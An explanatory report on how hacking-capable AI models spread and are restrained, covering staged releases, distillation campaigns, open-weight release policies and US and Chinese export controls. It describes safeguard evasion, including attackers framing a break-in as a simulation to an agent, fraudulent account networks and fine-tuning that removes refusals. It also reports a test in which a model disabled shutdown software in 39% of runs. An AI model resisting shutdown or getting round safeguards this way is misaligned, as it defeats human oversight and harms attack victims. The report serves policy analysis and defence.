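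OpenAI released Astra to everyone else in stages. Organisations in Daybreak, its programme for security defenders, got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

OpenAI had already introduced two Daybreak tiers, Blue and Red, in August, as described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). It released them together with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests than the earlier model it is based on. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that ordinary models had turned down requests from many defenders. Organisations apply for Blue or Red according to their needs and eligibility, and OpenAI says approved ones see fewer refusals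 when they do authorised defensive work. OpenAI also plans to offer more of Astra's hacking abilities through Blue.

A separate hacking version of the new generation seems to have followed. Anthropic's November comparison table for Mythos 5.2 lists a "GPT-6 Cyber", which scored 61% on a test of simulated attacks, compared with 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. The two companies' scores come from different sets of tasks, so they don't show which model is better.

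The two companies have ended up with similar systems but moved at different speeds. Anthropic limited its model to selected users for two months before releasing a filtered version to the public, whereas OpenAI planned to release both versions within days. A shorter gap gives defenders less time to make repairs and relies more heavily on the filters, because many more people can start looking for ways past them sooner. Anthropic has also published a ledger that critics can scrutinize, but OpenAI has not named its testers, so outsiders cannot check who has the full version of Astra.

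### A model with few safeguards

SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was released on June 16. It gave the model offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve either research or weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

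CAISI (2026) was less critical, describing GLM-5.2's safeguards as mixed, although they allowed the model to help build exploits. It rated the model's hacking skill as equal to that of Opus 4.6, released in February. An attacker who wants help at that level can get it without a vetted account or a jailbreak. The blocks on Opus 4.7 therefore prevent less harm than its refusals suggest, because GLM-5.2 will do much of the same work.

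Z.ai could add the same kinds of filters to its own hosted version. That would make the service safer for casual users, but it would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

### How a restricted capability still spreads

Someone who steals a model's weights escapes every control described so far. In the best-known leak, in 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. Nobody had to break in, because many people outside Meta already had legitimate copies. Glasswing partners use Mythos through Anthropic's interface or a cloud company's, so a careless partner could leak the model's answers but not its weights. Inside the company, the weights are usually protected by letting few people and machines reach them and by watching for large transfers out of the network.

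Distillation spreads a capability without theft of weights, because a developer needs only the stronger model's answers. Developers usually collect these answers through the model's programming interface, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and over 23 million to Moonshot, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

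Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the number of exchanges does not show how much skill the other models gained. If Anthropic is right, though, some models that look independently trained got part of their ability from competing models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, during the period when Anthropic says the company was collecting Claude's answers.

CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports Anthropic's claim that Z.ai distilled hacking skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai reportedly tried Claude Fable 5 first, but the safeguards degraded the results, so it switched to an older Claude model and one from another laboratory. Fable's safeguards seem to have held, but they did not stop Z.ai from building a capable hacking model. When a laboratory guards only its newest model, others can still distill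 skills from its older models or from other laboratories' models.

Distillers particularly want the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers. Anthropic has responded with tighter usage limits, faster bans and a classifier that detects attempts to extract this reasoning. It also stops customers from editing the earlier parts of a conversation around the reasoning, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* extends this restriction to every account that uses the Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 interface. The company says the new defences have cut extraction by 90% to 99%, while its filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. It admits that it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the defences. The law offers little extra protection. Trade secret law covers information that a company tries to keep secret, as LawAI points out, but anyone with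 an account can see a model's ordinary answers.

Safeguards can also fail when an attacker lies about the purpose of a request. In August hackers told the coding agent Cursor that a break-in was a simulation and used it to attack seven companies, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Genuine security exercises involve the same steps, so the provider has to check the whole series of requests for other signs of an attack, such as a target that doesn't belong to the customer.

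On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had filters robust enough for a public release of Mythos-level hacking skills. A week later it released Fable 5. The evidence since then is encouraging but limited. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one case, which was about distillation, involved Fable or Mythos models. But Fable had been public for less than three months of that period, and the company can report only the misuse it notices.

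Resellers get around the identity checks by running networks of fraudulent accounts with false identities and stolen payment details. They sell access in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. One network held more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each account that Anthropic closed.

A customer with many accounts can also forward requests from people the provider never sees, which leaves the customer to check who those people are. Anthropic says that Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to secretly forward about 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude over ten days, while the users believed they were talking to Moonshot's own model, Kimi. One user, who Anthropic says was apparently affiliated with the Chinese military, wanted to analyse surveillance video of a particular person.

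Anthropic has tightened its checks on the types of account that fraudsters exploited most often, such as education and security research accounts, and it shares warning signs with other laboratories and cloud companies. Its Red Team tier uses phishing-resistant logins to make it harder for criminals to steal a vetted customer's login.

### What a provider can see and change

Anthropic could trace these campaigns because every request passed through its systems. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic there within 24 hours. Anthropic could not have detected these patterns from any single request, since many of the prompts looked like ordinary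 office work.

A provider can also respond to what it sees by changing a classifier for all users at once, sending risky questions to a weaker model, or closing an account, which Anthropic has sometimes done in under two hours. It can loosen a filter that blocks too many harmless requests. However, a provider sees only the activity on its own service, and distillers divide their traffic among Anthropic's interface, cloud platforms and rival providers. An attacker may therefore look like a small customer to each of them.

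A developer can't see the requests people send to a downloaded model. Whoever runs the copy becomes responsible for logging, monitoring and access control, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes. A criminal has no reason to do any of these. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Z.ai therefore had to correct GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights. It announced the model on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

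## Deciding whether to publish a model's weights

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer correct a mistake by adjusting a filter or closing an account. It therefore has to judge before release how dangerous the model would be without any service-level safeguards.

### Why publication cannot be undone

After the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator with open weights, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the model was withdrawn too late, and copies still circulate widely. Developers also cannot patch open-weight models after release, according to *Security Stress Test* by FAR.AI, a research organisation that tested DeepSeek V4-Pro. Once somebody shares a way to bypass a model's refusals, that method keeps working.

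A decision to withhold weights is much easier to reverse than a decision to publish them, because the developer can still publish later. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Waiting three months to publish a harmless model deprives users of it for three months, whereas the harm from publishing a dangerous one can continue for as long as anyone keeps a copy. It is therefore safer to err by waiting, provided the developer uses the time to learn more about the model or to help others prepare for it.

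### The order of the tests

A developer first tests the model with all service-level safeguards switched off. This shows what the model can do and how often its training makes it refuse.

The developer then trains a copy to be as dangerous as possible and repeats the tests. Attackers can train the model the same way once they have the weights, and a model that refuses every harmful request before this training may answer nearly all of them afterwards.

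Next, the developer compares the results with those of the best open-weight models, which anyone can already download, and the best closed models, whose capabilities providers can still control. Publishing a model that matches the best closed models would end that control.

The last step is to choose how to release the model. Besides publishing the weights or keeping them private, a developer can offer the model as a hosted service first, publish a smaller or weakened version, or delay publication while others fix their software.

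### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company first asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. "High" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

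In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker and trained an open-weight model further using OpenAI's best methods, an approach they called malicious fine-tuning. They assumed the attacker was a skilled group that could not build such a model from scratch but could spend at least a million dollars on computing time for the further training.

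They first trained the model to stop refusing. The altered model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The change mattered most on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the full biology training, the altered model scored above OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Testing only the released version would have been very misleading.

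The team trained one copy for biology, with access to web search, and another for hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions. They compared the biology copy with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models | Against o3 |
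|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that textbooks leave out | About level with Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Written questions on creating a threat | Level with all three, within the margin of error | Worse |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Clearly better | Worse |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. The fine-tuned model scored about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search. It still did worse than human experts at debugging laboratory protocols.

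The hacking results were weaker. Fine-tuning improved scores on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. No model, including o3, got through any of the five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws might accept that many failures, but someone attacking a live system would probably be detected.

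OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in either area even after this training. On the second question, OpenAI found that on most biology tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The company published the weights.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with them and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But their training data was small and their tools were basic, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. The first question, about reaching High, is therefore less settled than the second. Most of the tests also used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some scores had margins of error several points wide.

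### How the comparison has aged

Many of the model's hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits, making mistakes with its tools and giving up on promising approaches. Improving agents in general could therefore make them better at hacking without any special training, and newer models have done much better. In July 2026, for example, Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones, the simulated network attack. The tests differ, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the change. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues judged every model they had evaluated to be well below High for hacking, and in September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

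Most attackers today have no reason to choose R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, so a developer has to compare each new release with the strongest models available that month.

OpenAI's decision to publish probably matters less now, because attackers can download more capable models. But the estimate of gpt-oss's worst case has become less reliable, since people can combine the 2025 weights with newer tools and training data. A developer that wants its judgement to hold for several years needs to allow for these improvements.

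### DeepSeek's three tiers

For years, Chinese developers published little about safety testing. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news article, cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. The companies had published safety results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31 models. In December 2025, Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the documentation for DeepSeek's v3.2 model. The consequences were easier to see by the following autumn, when the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, as Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg.

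On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its rules for releasing models. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the four areas of risk the rules cover: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area, DeepSeek puts a model in one of three tiers by comparing it with other models.

| Tier | The model's level in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
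|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passing the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | An analysis of DeepSeek's red lines, strict protective measures, tests without safeguards, committee approval, and consideration of a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin |

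DeepSeek's red line is the level of risk it considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after protective measures, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains. For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers measures that keep working after release, which favours changes to the model itself over filters on the company's website.

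DeepSeek judges each area separately, so a model's overall ranking does not determine whether its weights can be released, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model that trails its rivals in general ability can still be L3 for hacking. If DeepSeek cannot show a safety margin for such a model, it can delay the release, release another version or limit some capabilities, Inc. Russia reports.

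DeepSeek also assesses the hosted service and the downloadable weights separately, so approval for one does not cover the other. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that every model whose weights DeepSeek plans to release must be tested in all four areas without service-level safeguards, although 程 lists such tests only as an L2 condition. Even a model in the lowest tier needs these tests, because comparing two filtered services reveals little about what people could do with the weights.

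The tests cover what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in each release channel reduce the risk enough. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a model is safe to release with open weights, because anyone who runs a downloaded copy can choose its instructions and retrain it. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate dropped to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, but DeepSeek cannot count on that lower rate in copies that other people run.

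An ethics committee of at least seven people oversees the policy and must approve any release of L2 or L3 weights. Its members come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. The people who approve a release therefore work for the company that expects to benefit from it. Such a committee can still stop a bad release, but 刘 doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety and commercial interests conflict.

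Outsiders will be able to check some of the work. DeepSeek promises to publish a summary of the test results and the reasons for each release decision in the model's documentation. It also commissioned an outside assessment of V4-Pro, which came out in November. But it records the L3 safety margin internally, and it says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same results show a margin.

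According to Delo.ua's *DeepSeek обмежить доступ до своїх найпотужніших моделей ШІ через ризик кібератак*, DeepSeek presents the rules as precautionary commitments that it will revise as expert opinion and international agreements develop. The company has not yet named a model it will keep closed. The first test of the rules will come when it has a model that customers want to download but that does not meet the conditions.

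### Thinking Machines' two questions

Thinking Machines, an American company founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company says it asks whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem, meaning the people and systems that would have to cope with misuse, is ready. An organisation is better prepared if it can fix its software early or catch an attack in progress.

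To answer the first question for Inkling, Thinking Machines ran its own safety tests, had four outside organisations test the model, and fine-tuned it to find its worst-case capabilities. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It considered this comparison necessary but insufficient, so it also asked whether Inkling would make harmful capabilities easier to use. Two models with the same score may not be equally useful to an attacker, and Inkling can work with images and sound as well as text and is easy for users to customise.

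DeepSeek's tiers depend on how a model compares with others, while the second question from Thinking Machines is about how well the rest of the world can defend itself. By that second test, a model that can hack could become safer to publish after hospitals and software companies repair their systems, even if its score stays the same. Thinking Machines has not set how much readiness is enough, so its approach leaves more to judgement than DeepSeek's tiers, which specify when its staff need extra tests and approval.

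Maintainers have been slow to fix open-source software under Project Glasswing, which suggests that getting ready takes a long time. A developer that waited to publish a model's weights until maintainers had fixed most of the reported flaws might wait for years.

Thinking Machines proposes staged release to learn without giving everyone the weights at once. A developer can offer the model through a monitored interface, let customers fine-tune it on the developer's computers, and give vetted defenders access. At each stage, it chooses the most open option that the evidence supports, including what it learned from earlier stages. It can stop if it finds serious misuse.

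These early stages work only if the weights stay with the developer, as the LLaMA leak showed. Hosted fine-tuning avoids that risk, though the developer still has to check what customers train the model to do.

Defenders learn by using a capable model, but each stage of a staged release also gives access to more people who might misuse it. More testing cannot remove this conflict. Moving slowly reduces the danger of misuse but gives other developers time to catch up. The capability lag in hacking is only four to seven months, so if a developer took a year over its stages, a rival could publish a similar model first.

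### Z.ai's warnings and Alibaba's closed flagship

Ding and Anderson report that before publishing GLM-5.3 in August 2026, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. The warnings were a form of adaptation because they helped possible victims prepare for a model that Z.ai still intended to release.

Advance warnings can protect organisations even if someone alters the model to remove its safeguards, because nobody can exploit a flaw that an organisation has already repaired. But Z.ai could warn people only about flaws it knew of, and anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can search for others. The two weeks between announcement and publication also left very little time for organisations that have to test an update before installing it.

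Under DeepSeek's later policy, GLM-5.3 would probably have been rated L2 for hacking. CAISI ranked it the strongest open-weight model at hacking, which would have ruled out L1, but it trailed the best closed models on Epoch's cyber index. An L2 release needs approval from DeepSeek's committee, but not the documented margin that the company requires at L3. On ExploitBench alone, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, so the choice of tests could have affected the tier.

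Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private. This protects against misuse of the new model more reliably than warnings do, because outsiders can use it only through a service that Alibaba controls. The decision doesn't affect existing copies of earlier Qwen models, which remain among the most downloaded open-weight models. TechNode also reported in December that Alibaba had released the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

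Safety may not be the only reason a company keeps the weights of its best model private. Customers who want the best Qwen model have to use a service that Alibaba controls, and Inc. Russia notes that DeepSeek's business customers could similarly become more dependent on its cloud service. China's government had also proposed limits on exporting AI tools capable of serious cyberattacks. Tencent and Moonshot responded to similar concerns by publishing models with reduced hacking abilities.

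### When the bar moves

Rules that compare a model with existing ones can permit a large increase in danger through a series of small steps. Suppose models take a hacking test scored out of 100, and a model scoring 80 can break into a typical hospital's computers without expert help. The strongest open-weight model scores 60. Developers A, B and C follow a relative rule that lets them publish a model if it scores no more than 5 points above the strongest open-weight model. The last column shows what would happen under a fixed limit of 75.

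| Next model | Score | Increase | Relative rule | Fixed limit of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's first | 65 | 5 | Publish | Publish |
| B's first | 70 | 5 | Publish | Publish |
| C's first | 75 | 5 | Publish | Publish |
| A's second | 80 | 5 | Publish | Withhold |

Under the relative rule, the fourth release gives everyone a model that can break into the hospital, even though no developer has added more than 5 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this kind of progression and recommend considering absolute risk as well as the risk added by a single release. OpenAI's two questions about gpt-oss covered both kinds of risk, since "High" was a fixed level and the comparison with other open-weight models was relative.

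DeepSeek's L1 tier would not cause the same increase by itself. If every developer published only models below the strongest open one, the highest open score would stay at 60. That score rises when companies publish L2 or L3 models, or when a developer ignores the rules. Suppose the best open model scores 75 and DeepSeek has an unpublished model that scores 78, which puts it in L2. If another company then publishes a model that scores 85, DeepSeek's unchanged model drops to L1.

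The upper bar also moves. If the best closed model scores 90, a new model that scores 92 is L3. If a closed laboratory then releases one that scores 97, the unpublished model that scored 92 becomes L2 and no longer needs a documented safety margin. These changes can happen quickly. In July 2026, Kimi K3 trailed leading Western models by a wide margin on hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. GLM-5.3 raised the open level the following month.

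DeepSeek has partly allowed for this. 程 reports that its risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution. That should help if DeepSeek measures the cumulative contribution from a fixed starting point, but if the starting point moves with every release, the cumulative figure will have the same weakness as the marginal one.

A fixed limit avoids the moving bar but may bind only the company that adopts it. In the example, suppose A accepts the limit of 75 and keeps its second model private, but B publishes a model that scores 80 two months later. A has delayed the spread of the capability by two months, which hospitals could use to repair their systems, but it loses customers to B and cannot extend the delay. If all three developers had accepted the limit, the open level would have stayed at 75 until another developer published a model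 that scored higher.

Once B's model is available, A can reasonably argue that publishing its own would add little risk. An attacker who wants a score of 80 can already download B's model, so A would give up the benefits of openness by withholding its own, without protecting many people. This is a good argument for a single developer that cannot influence the others, and it is why DeepSeek allows L1 releases with fewer conditions.

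The argument is weaker if A's model differs from B's in ways the score doesn't measure. A's model might run on a laptop while B's needs a data centre, be easier to fine-tune, or be better at one part of an attack despite having the same overall score. A therefore needs to compare the models on the particular skills it is worried about, and to include cost and ease of use, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling.

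Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues for tolerating open weights for now. It predicts that closed models will stay about six months ahead of open ones. If the closed models are aligned, meaning they reliably do what people intend, and the open ones are dangerous, the closed models would have those six months to warn people and help them prepare. The essay also predicts that governments will react strongly after the first serious AI-assisted attacks, long before society collapses, and that campaigning for a ban before those attacks would use up political support and fail. More than a hundred companies had recently signed an open letter supporting open weights.

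The essay acknowledges that this may not work for bioterrorism. Attempts are so rare that models could go from slightly helpful to extremely helpful before anyone tries, with no small attack to serve as a warning. The strategy also assumes that governments can limit the damage once they react. A ban could stop companies from publishing new models, but the attackers would still have the one they used.

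## Government controls on the spread of models

DeepSeek can change its release rules at any time, and no other developer has to follow them, but a government can make rules that bind every developer in its territory. It can also use export controls, laws that require a licence before certain goods or knowledge go to foreigners. Since 2025 the United States and China have both tried to apply these laws to AI models.

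### What a state can control

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only if they target the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is something that people need to get a capability and that few suppliers can provide. American and Chinese rules have targeted four chokepoints.

| What a foreigner obtains | What the state can require | What escapes |
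|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips, bought or rented | A licence for the shipment | Smuggled chips |
| Weights that the developer keeps private | A licence before a copy goes abroad | Stolen copies |
| Access to a hosted model | A licence to serve foreign users | False accounts and resellers |
| Technical help, such as source code or training methods | A licence, or a veto on the sale of a company | Published research |

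The last three controls do not cover published weights, because a download involves no customer record or contract that a government could inspect. A government could order developers to check who downloads a model, but Just Security points out that such checks would end open access and do little about domestic misuse.

A state can still pressure the companies that host or run a published model. Lawfare reports that one American proposal would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". Either measure would deter ordinary businesses, but a criminal who already has a copy could ignore both.

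Hardware limits criminals somewhat more. Running the most capable open models at full capacity can require millions of dollars of equipment, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), so many users have to rent it. A government could require rental companies to identify their customers. But AISI's simulated attacks with GLM-5.2 cost so little that a rental company would have trouble noticing a job that small.

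### The American rule on weights

On January 13, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It covered chips and, for the first time, the weights of some closed models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, a model's weights needed an export licence if training, including any fine-tuning, had taken at least 10^26 operations. The requirement applied to every country, and BIS would refuse applications by default unless the destination was on a specified list. It also applied to weights trained abroad on chips subject to American controls.

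The rule had three exclusions:

- It did not cover published weights.
- It did not cover a closed model that a developer had built from published weights, unless the extra training exceeded 10^25 operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher.
- It did not cover a closed model that had taken less computing power to train than the largest published one.

The last exclusion meant that the limit could change, much as the thresholds in DeepSeek's tiers do. Suppose a company has a closed model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and needs a licence to send it abroad. If a developer anywhere publishes a model that took 4 × 10^26 operations, the company no longer needs the licence.

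When BIS issued the rule, it did not believe that any existing model met the conditions. The threshold has since turned out to be a poor guide to hacking ability. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), citing Epoch AI, reports that the Chinese models with the most training had used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations by October 2026, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. A control at that level would therefore have missed GLM-5.3, despite its skill at building exploits, even if Z.ai had kept the weights private.

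BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The replacement rule drops the control on model weights and focuses on chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The new rule is also meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they cannot buy. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites. The exporter must also find out how the operator checks its customers. If the operator won't explain, BIS presumes the exporter knew where the computing power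 was going.

These provisions could slow the training of a large Chinese model. They do little to stop a criminal from renting a few machines to run a model that is already public, because the limit is high and depends on where the customer's company is based.

### Hosted access as an export

The US government also tried to control models whose weights never left Anthropic's systems. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking skills, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

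According to the article, the letter was novel in two ways. The department treated the model itself as a controlled item, rather than only its weights or source code, and it treated access to the model as an export. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Export law calls giving them access a "deemed export". In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former US official Chris McGuire said that the Biden administration had generally exempted controls on emerging technology from this rule because it worried about the effect on American business.

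Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, a second letter on June 26 exempted certain trusted partners from the licence for Mythos 5, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with added safeguards. The government never published the order in the Federal Register, its official journal.

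The order showed that a state can restrict access to a hosted model within hours. But nationality is a poor way to identify misuse. If Anthropic had been able to distinguish users by nationality, the order would have blocked a Canadian hospital's security team but not an American criminal. The vetting Anthropic already did for Mythos is much better targeted.

### China's draft of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI. The draft would ban exports of six of these 23 and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

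The draft would ban AI tools that generate malicious code and help it evade detection, if they meet specified thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would require a licence for AI tools that find software flaws and exceed certain benchmarks. These rules are meant to separate attack from defence, although both begin with finding a flaw.

General-purpose models come under a separate entry. A developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code or training methods of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

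- Training took at least 10^26 operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks among the top ten in the world in certain respects.

ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model that met the first condition and four that met the second, including Kimi K3. Developers could avoid the size limit by building slightly smaller models. The ranking condition is vaguer. The draft names no official ranking, and it counts safety, training efficiency and usage as well as performance. A model that is mediocre at hacking could therefore need a licence because it is widely used.

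Under China's export controls, how a developer supplies a model matters as much as what the model can do. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and the commerce ministry's published answers describe the rules for each method of supply.

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| The weights are already public | No control |
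| The developer publishes the weights for the first time | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Users reach it through an app or programming interface | No control |
| The developer installs it on servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic on the developer's own cloud |

The draft therefore leaves most open-weight releases alone. The ministry says an automatic licence would let exports go ahead almost as soon as the company reports them. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models if it chose to.

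Attack tools face a stricter rule. They are also exempt if already public, but automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies, not banned ones. A company therefore seems to have no legal way to release an unpublished tool abroad if the tool meets the conditions of the ban. It is less clear how the ban applies to a general model that can write exploits among other things. Moonshot and Tencent have trained their latest models to be worse at hacking without waiting for clarification.

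Comments on the draft closed on November 15. It was still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), and Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) says its final scope is still undecided. One part took effect immediately, and since October 16 exporters have had to register with the commerce ministry before transferring or licensing any listed technology abroad, including model weights. So far, registration has given the government information without stopping releases by DeepSeek and MiniMax, which, according to a state-media account quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, registered within a week and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing.

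Preventing misuse is only one of the draft's purposes. ChinaTalk describes the controls on leading models mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property, and those on attack tools as protection for the state. The concern for intellectual property may explain why the draft would require a licence to give a foreign company the weights of a leading model, but would let the same company use the model through an interface. The interface protects the developer's secrets, but it prevents misuse only if the developer's filters are effective.

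### The case for nonproliferation

The most ambitious argument for government control borrows from nuclear policy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that states keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They expect the great powers to have such AI anyway and to restrain each other through threats of sabotage. Their case for nonproliferation rests on three premises:

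1. A few people with capable AI could cause a catastrophe, for example by engineering a bioweapon or attacking critical infrastructure.
2. These people's access depends on things that states and companies can control, namely advanced chips, private weights and hosted services.
3. All states, even rivals, have an interest in denying them that access.

If all three are true, states should track chips and stop smuggling, as they do with uranium. They should help protect weights from theft and give companies reasons to detect misuse, much as firms that make DNA to order screen requests for known pathogens.

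In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that misuse is a real risk but doubt that access to a model determines whether an attack succeeds. Someone planning a biological attack also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a government can make each of these harder to get. In cybersecurity, automated tools have found flaws faster than any human for years. These tools have been free to download, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders had better access to their own systems.

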